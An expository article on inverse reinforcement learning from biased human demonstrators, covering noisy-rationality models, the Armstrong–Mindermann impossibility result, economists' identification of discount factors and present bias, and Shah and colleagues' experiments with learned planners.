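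Shah and colleagues consider a graduate student who starts a paper early but still misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. They ask how an observer could tell which is true if the observer assumes noisy rationality, since the likelihood then doesn't include either bias.

Assuming the wrong bias is no better. An observer who decides that the student strongly prefers immediate rewards will infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, when the student did it only to get the paper submitted. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that deletes the draft so that the student can have the "joy" of writing it again.

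Now suppose the student makes the same mistake on ten papers. If each late paper were a random slip with a probability of 10%, ten in a row would have a probability of one in ten billion. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will find it far more plausible that the student doesn't mind being late. With a hierarchical prior, the observer will also expect the student not to mind if the eleventh paper is late, before the student starts it.

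Shah made a similar point in a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. To keep believing in the true reward, an observer using the Boltzmann model would have to believe that the person tosses a coin in each situation and gets tails every time. The observer would more easily conclude that the person wanted the bad outcome.

An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose someone can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 after two steps, and each step of delay halves what a reward is worth to them. The later reward is worth 3 × ½ × ½ = 0.75 to them now, so they usually take the immediate reward. With η = 1, they wait for the larger reward 44% of the time.

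The observer knows that the immediate reward is 1 and that η is 1, but assumes that the person does not discount. If the later reward is r, the Boltzmann model gives

log(P(wait) / P(take 1 now)) = r − 1

The person's choices put the left-hand side at −0.25, so the observer infers r = 0.75, a quarter of the true value. (One could call this person impatient rather than mistaken, but the estimate of the later reward is wrong either way.)

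Adding more tasks of the same kind makes the problem worse. The table shows the typical estimate of the average later reward when the true later reward is 3 in every task and the observer sees 100 choices per task.

| Tasks | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.35 to 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.71 to 0.79 |

Sharing makes the observer more certain of the wrong answer, removing uncertainty that might have prompted caution. It does not create the error, because fitting each task separately would also give 0.75 on average.

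Sharing also carries the error over to new tasks. Suppose the true later rewards vary from task to task, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The observer will infer a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of only 0.2, because discounting shrinks the differences between tasks as well as the mean. Now suppose the later reward in a new task is really 6. After the person waits once, the observer's estimate rises from 0.75 to about 0.77. A long record of choices would bring it close to 1.5, which is still a quarter of the true value.

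### Why keep the planner fixed?

It is easy to write down a model that includes a bias. The usual likelihood for several tasks is

Π_i P(demonstrations of task i | R_i)

and one could add a parameter b that describes the person's planning errors:

Π_i P(demonstrations of task i | R_i, b)

In the example above, b would be the factor by which each step of delay reduces a reward. The rewards could still share a prior. If someone supplies the right value of b, existing methods need little change. Schwarzer and colleagues accordingly credit meta-learning methods with handling suboptimal behaviour only when its form is known in advance.

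Leaving b unknown is much harder. The most basic obstacle, proved by Armstrong and Mindermann, is that an unrestricted planner makes any reward compatible with any behaviour, so the researcher has to make further assumptions. Using one b for all of a person's tasks is a substantial assumption. Shah and colleagues make it, but concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks because they rely on domain-specific rules of thumb.

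Computing time is another likely reason. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's simple sampler must already solve a decision problem for every candidate reward, and trying ten values of b with each candidate would multiply that work by ten. Gleave and Habryka dropped the Bayesian approach because it was too slow even with a fixed planner, so they had little reason to add another unknown.

Noisy rationality also has merits as a model. Filan suggested to Shah that the variety of human biases might be an argument for the Boltzmann model, since it assumes so little about which mistakes people make. Shah mostly agreed, saying that a useful model has to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, and that the Boltzmann model does both. But Shah expected it to need more data than a model with the correct biases, and thought it would probably settle on the wrong reward when people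 err systematically.

This is a good argument against guessing at a specific bias from a handful of demonstrations. It is weaker when there are many tasks, because the extra data reduce the risk of mistaking noise for a bias but do not reduce the error from leaving the bias out. Shah and colleagues propose meta-learning a prior over planners as future work, which would apply the tools of multi-task IRL to the planner, where they have not yet been used.

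### The test demonstrators had no biases to find

In Gleave and Habryka's gridworld, Xu and colleagues' SpriteWorld and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's random decision problems, the simulated demonstrators followed the same planner that the learner assumed.

Testing an algorithm on data that fits its assumptions is a sensible way to check that it works. If it fails when its assumptions are true, there is no point in trying it on people. But this data contains no systematic biases, so the experiment can't show that the method misses them, and a researcher who saw only such results would have no reason to change the planner.

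In a simulation, the researcher knows the true reward and can measure the error in the inferred one. Shah and colleagues simulated their biased demonstrators for this reason, and because they needed more data than they could easily have collected from people. Real people have biases, but usually nobody knows their true rewards. If a commuter takes a slow route every day, a researcher can't check whether the commuter misjudges the traffic or likes the view.

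Researchers can avoid this problem by telling people what to aim for. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did this when they asked a person to drive a simulated car in four styles. The "safe" driver was to avoid collisions and the edge of the road, while the "nasty" driver was to hit every car and not mind leaving the road. This gave them one person's behaviour on four tasks with known goals. Comparing the drives with the best possible driving for each style might have revealed a repeated error, such as changing lanes too late.

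They used the drives only to form clusters and to teach the learner a style, which was all their purpose required. The data would also have been limited as evidence about biases, because the only driver was acting a part and the reward had just three features. Similarly, Li and Burdick's patients leaned in directions that a physician called out, so the researchers also knew the instructed goal, but they summarised each patient's performance as a correlation between rewards and did not model how the patient planned the movement.

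### The scores measured something else

Most of these researchers judged an inferred reward by how well an agent does when it plans optimally for that reward. Choi and Kim, and Xu and colleagues, used the expected value difference. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, and Gleave and Habryka, used closely related measures. Choi and Kim also scored how well their clusters matched the true grouping.

Xu and colleagues also measured success rate, in simulated houses where the agent saw through a first-person camera. The agent had to go to an object, such as a cup, or pick it up and take it to another room. After five demonstrations, their method MandRIL succeeded on 77.3% of new tasks in familiar houses and 82.6% in unfamiliar ones, compared with 65.4% and 76.5% for a reward network trained from scratch. The gain was larger on the harder tasks that involved carrying something. But success rate measures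 only whether the agent completed the task. If the demonstrator had always taken a needless detour, the success rate would not have shown whether the learner treated the detour as a mistake or a preference.

A subtler problem is that the score depends on whether the tester values delayed rewards the way the demonstrator does. In the delayed-reward example, an agent that plans for the inferred rewards of 1 now and 0.75 later will take the 1. If the tester, like the demonstrator, halves the value of a reward at each step, the agent loses nothing, because the later reward of 3 is worth only 0.75. If the tester does not discount, the agent has given up 3 for 1 and lost 2.

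In the experiments in the table, the demonstrator, the learner and the tester all used the same discount factor, and nobody had to decide which parts of the behaviour the person would want an assistant to correct.

Even when a score reveals a loss, it doesn't show the cause. A loss of 2 could come from a bias, too few demonstrations, or the wrong prior.

Measuring how well the model predicts behaviour would not reveal the error here either. The observer's model, with a later reward of 0.75 and no discounting, predicts that the person will wait 44% of the time. The true model, in which a later reward of 3 is halved once for each of the two steps of delay, makes the same prediction. The two models fit equally well as long as every task has the same two-step delay.

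Shah and colleagues did try to learn biases, but their main score was also the reward obtained by planning optimally for the inferred reward. Shah told Filan that scoring well in their gridworlds mostly meant finding the square with the highest reward.

### Two partial exceptions

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf came closest among the early researchers. Their introduction describes experts who attempt the same task but whose "different preferences and biases" affect the solutions they choose. However, they don't define these biases, and elsewhere they use the word for a statistician's prior beliefs, so "biases" may mean little more than inclinations towards certain solutions.

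The rationality coefficient in their reward-policy prior measures how reliable someone is but not which way they err. Suppose the observer of the delayed choice somehow learned that the later reward really is 3, while still assuming no discounting. With coefficient η, the model would give

log(P(wait) / P(take 1 now)) = η(3 − 1)

The person's choices put this at −0.25, which would require η = −0.125. But the coefficient cannot be negative in their model. The closest it can get is zero, which predicts that the person waits 50% of the time instead of 44%. The observer would conclude that the person chooses at random, and would miss their tendency to choose the earlier reward.

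Their policy-optimality prior, which depends only on how much value a policy loses, does allow for systematic mistakes. Without discounting, someone who waits for a reward of 3 only 44% of the time loses 1.12 on average compared with always waiting.

This makes the method less certain when it is wrong. Suppose an observer considers only two values for the later reward, 0.75 and 3, and uses an exponential prior with rate 2 on the size of the loss. The true value, 3, keeps a probability of about 7% however long the record is. Under the Boltzmann likelihood with η = 1, 100 choices would make 0.75 more than 10²⁴ times as probable as 3, if the two began equally probable. An observer using the policy-optimality prior would still favour the wrong value, but other evidence could change their mind.

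However, the size of a loss doesn't show which way a person erred. Suppose a second person can have 3 now or 1 later, and waits 56% of the time. This person is too patient, whereas the first was too hasty, but both lose 1.12. An observer who knew only the sizes of people's losses could not tell whether they tend to wait too long or not long enough, and so could not correct for that tendency on a new task.

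Much later, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) treated part of the planner as unknown. It reversed the usual multi-task problem by giving all the experts the same reward function but letting each have a different, unknown discount factor. In one example, some intensive care teams take patients off a ventilator sooner than others. In the model, these teams give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition.

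IRL researchers usually choose the discount factor first and then infer the reward. Yao and colleagues show how this can go wrong in the maximum causal entropy model. Suppose the conditions are met under which the right discount factors would identify the reward. With the wrong ones, either no reward explains all the experts, so the researcher can at least tell that something is wrong, or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may be the wrong reward. The observer in the two-room example, who mistook an unreliable person for an impatient one, similarly reached a unique but false answer.

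Yao and colleagues also show how much trouble a single unknown planning parameter can cause. When they extended a standard linear-programming method in the obvious way, it sometimes gave several experts the same discount factor, and so could not explain why the experts behaved differently. They fixed this by finding the states where the experts' policies can be told apart, then choosing the reward that makes each expert's own action clearly better there. For any given set of discount factors, this is a linear program. But trying ten possible factors for each of five experts would mean solving 100,000 linear programs, so they used a search method that needs fewer trials.

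In the maximum-entropy version, maximising the likelihood also makes the model match the experts' feature counts, provided the discount factor is known and the reward is linear. Yao and colleagues prove that this no longer holds when the discount factors are unknown, so the maximum-likelihood solution may not reproduce the experts' behaviour.

Yao and colleagues found in their experiments that with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors was usually compatible with everyone's behaviour. This is encouraging, but the experts had to share exactly the same reward, and each had to be optimal for their own discount factor, apart from the noise that the maximum-entropy version allows. They also treat a short horizon as a legitimate difference between experts, not as an error to correct.

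Observing more people would not solve the problem in the delayed-reward example. Each new person adds one waiting rate but also one unknown discount factor, so there is always one more unknown than there are observations. Yao and colleagues could do better because their experts acted in many states, and a single discount factor had to account for all of an expert's choices.

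## Can behaviour on many tasks separate a bias from a preference?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone can never separate a person's planner from their rewards. Watching the person on many tasks doesn't remove this problem, because the observer still has to infer both from the same behaviour. But it looks more promising than watching more people, since a single planner might account for all of one person's choices.

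### Any reward fits any behaviour

The proof assumes that the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. A planner p and a reward function R form a compatible pair if p(R) = π.

For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns π. For example, someone who walks to the library every day might want only to go to the storeroom, but have a planner that sends them to the library whatever they want.

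That planner is easy to dismiss, because it takes no account of what the person wants. A planner that works against the person's wants is harder to rule out. For any planner p, define its negative by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

If p maximises reward, −p minimises it. Someone who values the café, library and storeroom at 1, 2 and 0 and plans perfectly behaves exactly like someone who values them at −1, −2 and 0 and plans as badly as possible. An assistant that inferred the negative values would steer this person to the storeroom, because 0 is the highest of the three.

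Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a pair of planner and reward function under which the person never errs. The reward function gives 1 to whatever action the person takes in each state and 0 to every other action, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

An assistant that cannot narrow down the reward also cannot guarantee low regret, where a policy's regret is the value it loses compared with the best policy. For any policy the assistant follows, its regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap in value between the best and worst policies for R, so one of them is at least half of that gap. If R is the reward with the largest gap, that gap is the worst possible regret, and the assistant risks at least half of it.

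Amin and Singh could remove their "experimental" ambiguity by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough environments. More environments won't necessarily remove the ambiguity between a bias and a preference, because an unrestricted planner can behave in any way in each environment.

### Does a preference for simple explanations help?

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help separate a bias from a preference.

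A compatible pair can't be much simpler than the policy, because a few extra instructions (run the planner on the reward) turn the pair into the policy. The strange pairs are barely more complex than the policy. For instance, the planner that ignores the reward is the policy plus an instruction to return it. These pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity of any compatible pair.

A sensible pair of planner and reward is probably not among the simplest that fit a person's policy, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what people pay but not what they would have paid without the bias, so a sensible pair needs extra information.

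The negated pair is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one. Suppose a prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of program. If the minus signs add four bits, the observer starts with odds of 16 to 1 in favour of the sensible pair, and no behaviour will change those odds.

One reply is that program length depends on the programming language, and some language could express the sensible pair in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as changing a sign take short programs. The reply does expose a gap in their proof, which shows that the strange pairs are close to the minimum length but not that they are shorter than the sensible pair. But to design a language that favours the sensible pair, an observer must already know which pair is sensible.

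Another reply is that goals and plans may be the most compact description of human behaviour, so the shortest program for the policy might contain a sensible planner and a sensible reward. But a planner that ignores its reward can use that same program internally, even when it is paired with a reward of zero. The observer would still have to recognise the sensible planner and reward inside that program.

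Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She might want to win money and judge from the cards that she is ahead. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he is ahead. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand. If Alice were a program, we could tell from variables with names like "card estimate" which account was true, but nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

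Other measures of complexity don't obviously do better. Counting running time still leaves the reward-ignoring planner among the simplest explanations. Limiting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward's, also fails, because some strange pairs have a trivial planner and the rest have a trivial reward. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude those pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to allow mixtures that use one trick in some states and another elsewhere.

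The choice between the two explanations matters even if both predict the same behaviour. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares them to two scientific theories that make identical predictions. Either theory will do for prediction, but an assistant has to act on the reward it infers, and acting on −R is as harmful as acting on R is helpful.

The most important reply to the theorem is that people judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that an observer who starts with a few of them can infer the rest from data. So the theorem does not make the inference hopeless, but the observer needs some belief about which planners or rewards are plausible.

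### Testing three assumptions

Shah and colleagues proposed three such beliefs. The first is that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. This rules out some explanations of behaviour. For example, a planner that ignores the reward must return the same policy for every task in the same grid, so it cannot explain someone who heads for gold on one task and silver on another.

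But no number of tasks can rule out the negated explanation, as Shah and colleagues point out. If the observer flips the sign of every reward on every task, one reward-minimising planner reproduces all the behaviour, because the minus signs cancel on each task.

The assumption is also doubtful for people with habits specific to one kind of task. The graduate student who underestimates the time a paper takes may know how long the daily train journey takes. An observer who corrected both estimates would send the student to the station too early. To avoid this, the observer needs to know which tasks are similar enough to share a planner, and may not be able to learn that from behaviour either.

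The next assumption is that the person's planning is close to optimal, which excludes the reward-minimising planner. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the rewards the learner inferred led to about 86% of the available reward when it started from a near-optimal planner, compared with 3% when it did not.

However, assuming that people behave near-optimally also makes real biases harder to see. The short-sighted library-lover who goes to the café every day loses 0.8 on each trip, while a café-lover who does the same loses nothing. An observer who prefers near-optimal explanations will therefore infer that the person loves the café. If rewards are unrestricted, this observer never has to infer a bias, because a reward of 1 for whatever the person does makes any behaviour optimal. The assumption settles the sign of the reward, but to identify a bias, the observer must also restrict how rewards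 vary between tasks.

Alternatively, the observer may know the reward on some tasks. Take the person who can have 1 now or a later reward after two steps, with a rationality coefficient η of 1. Let b be the fraction of its value that a reward keeps over two steps. If the observer knows that the later reward is 3 and sees the person wait 44% of the time, then

3b − 1 = −0.25

and b = 0.25. On another task with the same delay, the later reward r is unknown and the person waits 62% of the time. Now 0.25r − 1 = 0.5, so r = 6.

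If η is unknown too, the equation becomes η(3b − 1) = −0.25, which has many solutions. Another task with a known later reward of 7 would determine both η and b. If the person waits 68% of the time in that task, then η(7b − 1) = 0.75, and the two equations give η = 1 and b = 0.25.

This is the strongest of the three assumptions, because it lets the observer measure the bias directly. But the observer will mistake any error in the reward it takes as known for a bias. If the person never discounts and values the item at 0.75, an observer who believes it is worth 3 will again conclude that b = 0.25, and will then infer rewards that are four times too large on every other two-step task.

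Paying people for a specific result can make the known rewards more believable, although people may still care about effort or boredom. Shah and colleagues instead rely on our strong prior beliefs about what people want in some situations. Both sources of information lie outside the observed behaviour, as the impossibility result requires. The observer still needs the person to plan the same way on tasks with known and unknown rewards.

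### Varying the delay

Well-chosen tasks can sometimes reveal a bias even when no reward is known in advance. When every task had a two-step delay, a reward of 3 that loses half its value at each step could not be distinguished from a reward of 0.75 that loses nothing. The person could instead choose between a reward of 1 now and the same item, worth 3, after a delay of zero to three steps. Each row of rewards in the table explains those choices perfectly.

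| | No delay | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the person chooses the item | 88% | 62% | 44% | 35% |
| Inferred reward if delay has no effect | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Inferred reward if each step keeps 80% of the value | 3 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Inferred reward if each step keeps 50% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inferred reward if each step keeps 25% | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

Only a discount factor of one half gives the item the same reward on every task. The choices therefore determine the discount factor, but only if the observer assumes that the reward is constant. That assumption is reasonable for a banknote but not for a bowl of soup, which is worth less after three steps on the counter even to a perfectly patient person.

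The person might instead dislike waiting. Someone who does not discount would make exactly the same choices if the first, second and third steps of waiting took 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 off the item's value. A more valuable item would distinguish the two explanations, because discounting removes a fraction of the item's value while dislike of waiting removes a fixed amount. With an item worth 6 and a three-step delay, the discounter would wait 44% of the time and the person who dislikes waiting 91%.

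The four delays also test the observer's assumptions, because a constant reward and a single discount factor are only two unknowns. If the inferred values had been 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.75, no single discount factor would have fitted them all. The observer would then know that some assumption was wrong, but not whether the item had changed or the person discounted in a different way.

### What economists have proved about time preferences

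The table is a small case of a general result about dynamic discrete choice models, which economists use and which include the momentary shocks Kang described. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) proved that for any discount factor, any distribution of the shocks, and any current and future rewards for one reference option, exactly one set of rewards for the other options reproduces the observed choices.

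Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with an extreme example from 1993. For every person who plans ahead, there is a possible person with a discount factor of zero who behaves the same way. Someone who saves for retirement might care about the future, or might care only about today and enjoy saving. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, except that only one feature of the planner, the discount factor, is in doubt.

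Economists usually solve this by finding something that changes a person's future prospects without changing the current reward. They call this an exclusion restriction, and the constant item with a varying delay is a simple version. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) describes a real example from American drug insurance. Patients paid 25% of the cost of their medicine while their yearly spending was between $275 and $2,510, and then 100% up to $5,726. Patients who ignore the future cut back only after crossing $2,510, while those who look ahead cut back as they approach it late in the year. The observer must assume that a prescription's value to the patient doesn't depend on how much the patient has already spent.

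Abbring and Daljord show that each such restriction gives one equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. Apart from values very close to 1, only finitely many discount factors can satisfy it, but there may be more than one. In an example with three states and two choices, 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. This can happen because a person may care little about a large difference in future prospects or a lot about a small one, and the size of that difference depends on the discount factor. The delay example has a single answer because nothing else happens after the item arrives. Abbring and Daljord also prove that only one answer is possible in problems where the person decides only when to stop.

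Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) instead assumed that rewards follow a formula with a few unknown parameters. According to Abbring and Daljord, this can identify the discount factor without an exclusion restriction. But they also cite work by Norets and Tang showing that, with almost no restrictions on the distribution of the noise, every discount factor from 0 to 1 remains possible even if the form of the rewards is known.

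### When preferences change with time

A constant discount factor makes a person impatient but consistent, whereas many people are inconsistent. In an example from Richard Thaler, they prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Economists call this present bias, and often model it by giving a reward t > 0 steps away a weight of βδᵗ, where δ is the ordinary discount factor and a β below 1 reduces the weight of every reward that isn't immediate.

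Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, used women's decisions about breast-cancer screening to try to estimate β, δ and the β that people expect to have in future. One exclusion restriction was whether a woman's mother was still alive or had died after the age of 70, which may affect the woman's expected health but not the immediate unpleasantness of a scan. They estimated β at 0.72 and the β that the women expected to have in future at 0.99, so the women favoured the present but hardly expected to do so in future.

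These estimates should be treated with caution. Abbring and Daljord argue in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* (2019) that Fang and Wang's main theorem does not establish whether the data can identify such a model, and that its proof is incorrect and incomplete. The model may still be identifiable despite these flaws.

In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025, written in 2020) prove a sounder theorem for people who correctly foresee their own present bias. Without restrictions, any β and δ fit the choices, as before. Two exclusion restrictions give two polynomial equations in β and δ, which have finitely many solutions if the polynomials share no factor. In a problem that ends at time T, with restrictions at times t₁ and t₂, there are then at most (T − t₁)(T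 − t₂) solutions.

The observer needs at least three periods to tell β and δ apart. In the second-to-last decision, only the product βδ matters, because a single step remains. Someone with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 then acts exactly like someone with β = 1 and δ = 0.5. Even in simulations with enough periods, Abbring and colleagues could estimate the product well but β and δ separately only poorly, because the two affect choices in such similar ways.

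Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for preferences that reverse when both options are delayed. Suppose a consistent person has β = 1 and δ = 0.5, and a present-biased person has β = 0.25 and δ = 1. Offered 1 now or 3 after two steps, both wait 44% of the time. If both options move one step further away, the consistent person chooses the larger reward 47% of the time and the present-biased person 62%. Abbring and colleagues also suggest looking for people who choose to restrict their future options, for example by locking away savings, since someone who expected to remain consistent would have no reason to do this.

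### What if the observer already knows the bias?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study what an observer can learn about an agent's reward once it knows how the agent plans. They focus on hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt) and fits human choices better than a constant discount factor. They note that exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to preference reversals.

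In their example, k = 1 and a gym membership costs 1. Exercising then costs 16, and its benefits, worth 30, arrive one step later. At the start, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so buying a membership and exercising looks better than going home, which is worth 0. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better.

The person's behaviour depends on how they handle the conflict. A resolute planner sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive planner buys the membership, expecting to use it, but then goes home. A sophisticated planner foresees this and doesn't buy the membership.

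Skalse and Abate prove that even if the observer knows that the person is naive, and knows the discount function and noise level, the behaviour cannot distinguish between rewards when switching from one to the other shifts the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount. These changes are much like those made by Φ in the lunchtime example. They do not affect which policy is best in the same environment if the discount factor is constant, but they can under hyperbolic discounting if an assistant evaluates the rewards more patiently than the person does.

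For example, a second naive person might enjoy buying the membership (a reward of 1), mildly dislike exercising (−1) and get no benefit from it. For both people, buying is worth 1 at the start and exercising is worth −1 at the gym. With η = 1, each buys a membership 73% of the time and, having bought one, exercises 27% of the time. An assistant that doesn't discount should encourage the first person to exercise, because the later benefit (30) outweighs the unpleasantness (16), but should leave the second alone.

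Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in almost any environment that ends after a limited number of steps, unless the person and the assistant discount the first step equally. But their theorems concern a single environment, and another task could distinguish these two people. If the benefits came at the same time as the exercise, the first person would nearly always exercise, while the second would still do so 27% of the time.

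### Is discounting an error?

Suppose the observer has established that each step of delay halves a reward's value to the person. This discounting could simply be a preference, as Yao and colleagues assumed for their medical teams. A person with a constant discount factor never regrets an earlier plan merely because time has passed, so their behaviour contains no sign of a mistake.

The same choices could also come from beliefs. If half of all promised items really disappear at each step, halving their value is correct reasoning about risk. If the items are safe but the person thinks they disappear, the person is mistaken. An assistant should respect the taste, reduce the real risk and correct the false belief, but the record of choices is identical in all three cases.

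Reversals are better evidence of a problem because the person's own preferences conflict, but someone still has to decide which preference counts. The gym member wants to exercise when buying the membership and wants to go home afterwards. Skalse and Abate note that "better" no longer has a single meaning for such a person, and they leave open which of their planners best describes people.

Naivety is the clearest error because a naive person wrongly predicts their own behaviour. An observer can check for it by comparing what people say they expect to do with what they then do. Fang and Wang mention that the economists Mahajan and Tarozzi had considered using people's stated expectations to estimate present bias in a study of insecticide-treated bed nets.

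Asking people which of their choices are mistakes is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that the order of questions can change what people say they value. In one study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

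## What happened when researchers tried to learn or model the bias?

Shah and colleagues tried to learn a demonstrator's planner from data without deciding in advance which bias to look for. They assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way on every task, and that either the rewards are known on some tasks or the planning is close to optimal. The results were mixed. Most later researchers have instead chosen a type of bias, written it into the model and estimated only its strength.

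### A planner with adjustable parts

Gradient descent can learn a planner only if the planner consists of adjustable numbers. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, which Tamar and colleagues had introduced in 2016. Ordinary value iteration applies the equation for Q∗ repeatedly until the values stop changing. On a grid, a move can only reach nearby cells, so its expected value is a weighted sum over a small patch of the map. Image-recognition networks use the same operation, called a convolution, and learn the weights. Choosing the best action in each cell corresponds to another standard operation, max-pooling. The network repeats both steps ten times, then outputs a probability for each action.

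In exact value iteration, the weights come from the true transition probabilities. The network learns its weights in training, so it can represent an overconfident planner by giving too much weight to the cell the agent is aiming for. But with only ten rounds, a reward much more than ten moves away may have little effect on the current choice, which could make the network slightly short-sighted whatever the demonstrator is like.

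The network f plays the role of the planner D(w, R). Its parameters θ are the same for every task, and the loss is

Σ_i cross-entropy(f_θ(w_i, R_i), π_i)

where π_i is the demonstrator's policy on task i. The loss is lower when the network gives more probability to what the demonstrator does. Adjusting θ while holding the rewards fixed trains the planner, and adjusting the rewards while holding θ fixed infers what the demonstrator wanted.

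Shah and colleagues combined these operations in two algorithms. The known-rewards algorithm trains the planner on tasks whose rewards are known, then freezes it and infers the rewards of the other tasks. The optimal-start algorithm is given none of the demonstrator's rewards. It trains the planner to imitate an optimal agent on simulated tasks, uses it to roughly estimate the demonstrator's rewards, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. This last step starts from a near-optimal planner but does not constrain it to stay near-optimal.

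### Twelve simulated demonstrators

The tests used random 14×14 grids with walls and seven cells that had positive or negative rewards. The six demonstrators were an optimal agent, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, and two hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. Each also had a noisy version, which applied the Boltzmann formula to its own, possibly biased, action values.

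Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid. The known-rewards algorithm also received the rewards for 7,000 of them and inferred the other 1,000. The optimal-start algorithm also trained on 7,000 simulated optimal policies. Shah and colleagues ran everything with ten random seeds.

For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either an optimal agent or a Boltzmann agent, then kept it fixed while inferring rewards. They also tried an exact planner in place of the network. The table shows the reward obtained by planning optimally for the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum available. The last two columns are averages of the relevant rows in the paper's appendix.

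| Planner | All twelve | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 67.0 | 86.6 | 47.4 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 79.7 | 74.6 | 84.8 |
| Network, known rewards | 89.5 | 86.6 | 92.5 |
| Network, optimal start | 86.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Network, random start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner | 71.9 | 95.8 | 48.1 |

On average, both learned planners did better than either fixed assumption. Without the optimal start, joint training produced almost worthless rewards.

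(The paper's text gives the optimal-start algorithm's score on the optimal demonstrator as 86.2%. That figure matches the appendix column for a variant that alternates between updating the planner and updating the rewards. The algorithm as described updates both together and scored 88.5% on that demonstrator, and the table above uses this version. The alternating variant averaged 85.0% over all twelve.)

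### Was approximate planning the problem?

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the performance lost by planning with a neural network. They based this on the optimal demonstrator, where the exact planner scored 98.1%, about 10 points more than either learned planner. The exact planner was soft value iteration, which uses a smoothed maximum so that gradient descent can work backwards from a policy to a reward.

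In the appendix, however, the exact planner averaged only 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators, well below both learned planners. It did very well on the six without noise but badly on the noisy ones, scoring just 8.7% on the noisy version of the optimal agent.

The network that assumed optimality showed almost the same pattern, scoring 8.5% on that demonstrator. The failures therefore seem to come from treating a noisy demonstrator as nearly optimal, rather than from whether the planning was exact. That assumption means interpreting random mistakes as deliberate choices. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the exact planner still scored 92.1% on the noisy underconfident agent and 83.4% on the noisy short-sighted one.

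Comparing the exact planner with the network that assumed optimality gives a fairer estimate of the loss from approximation, which was about nine points without noise and almost zero with it. Learning the planner from known rewards gained about ten points over assuming Boltzmann behaviour. "Dwarfed" is therefore too strong for the averages, although it fits the optimal demonstrator. An exact planner with the right amount of noise might have outperformed every method in the table, but Shah and colleagues did not include one.

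The noise-free rows also show a weakness in the test. The exact planner made no allowance for bias, yet it scored between 96% and 99% on four of the five biased demonstrators and 87.5% on the short-sighted one. According to Shah and colleagues, a good score mostly required finding the best cell, which an observer who assumes optimality can do as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches it.

There was therefore little to gain from learning a bias, and much of the learned planners' advantage probably came from fitting the noise. The best evidence that they learned more than the noise comes from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. The known-rewards algorithm scored about 99% on both, while the Boltzmann assumption and the optimal-start algorithm scored between 74% and 78%. Even this gain could come partly from a better estimate of how noisy those agents were.

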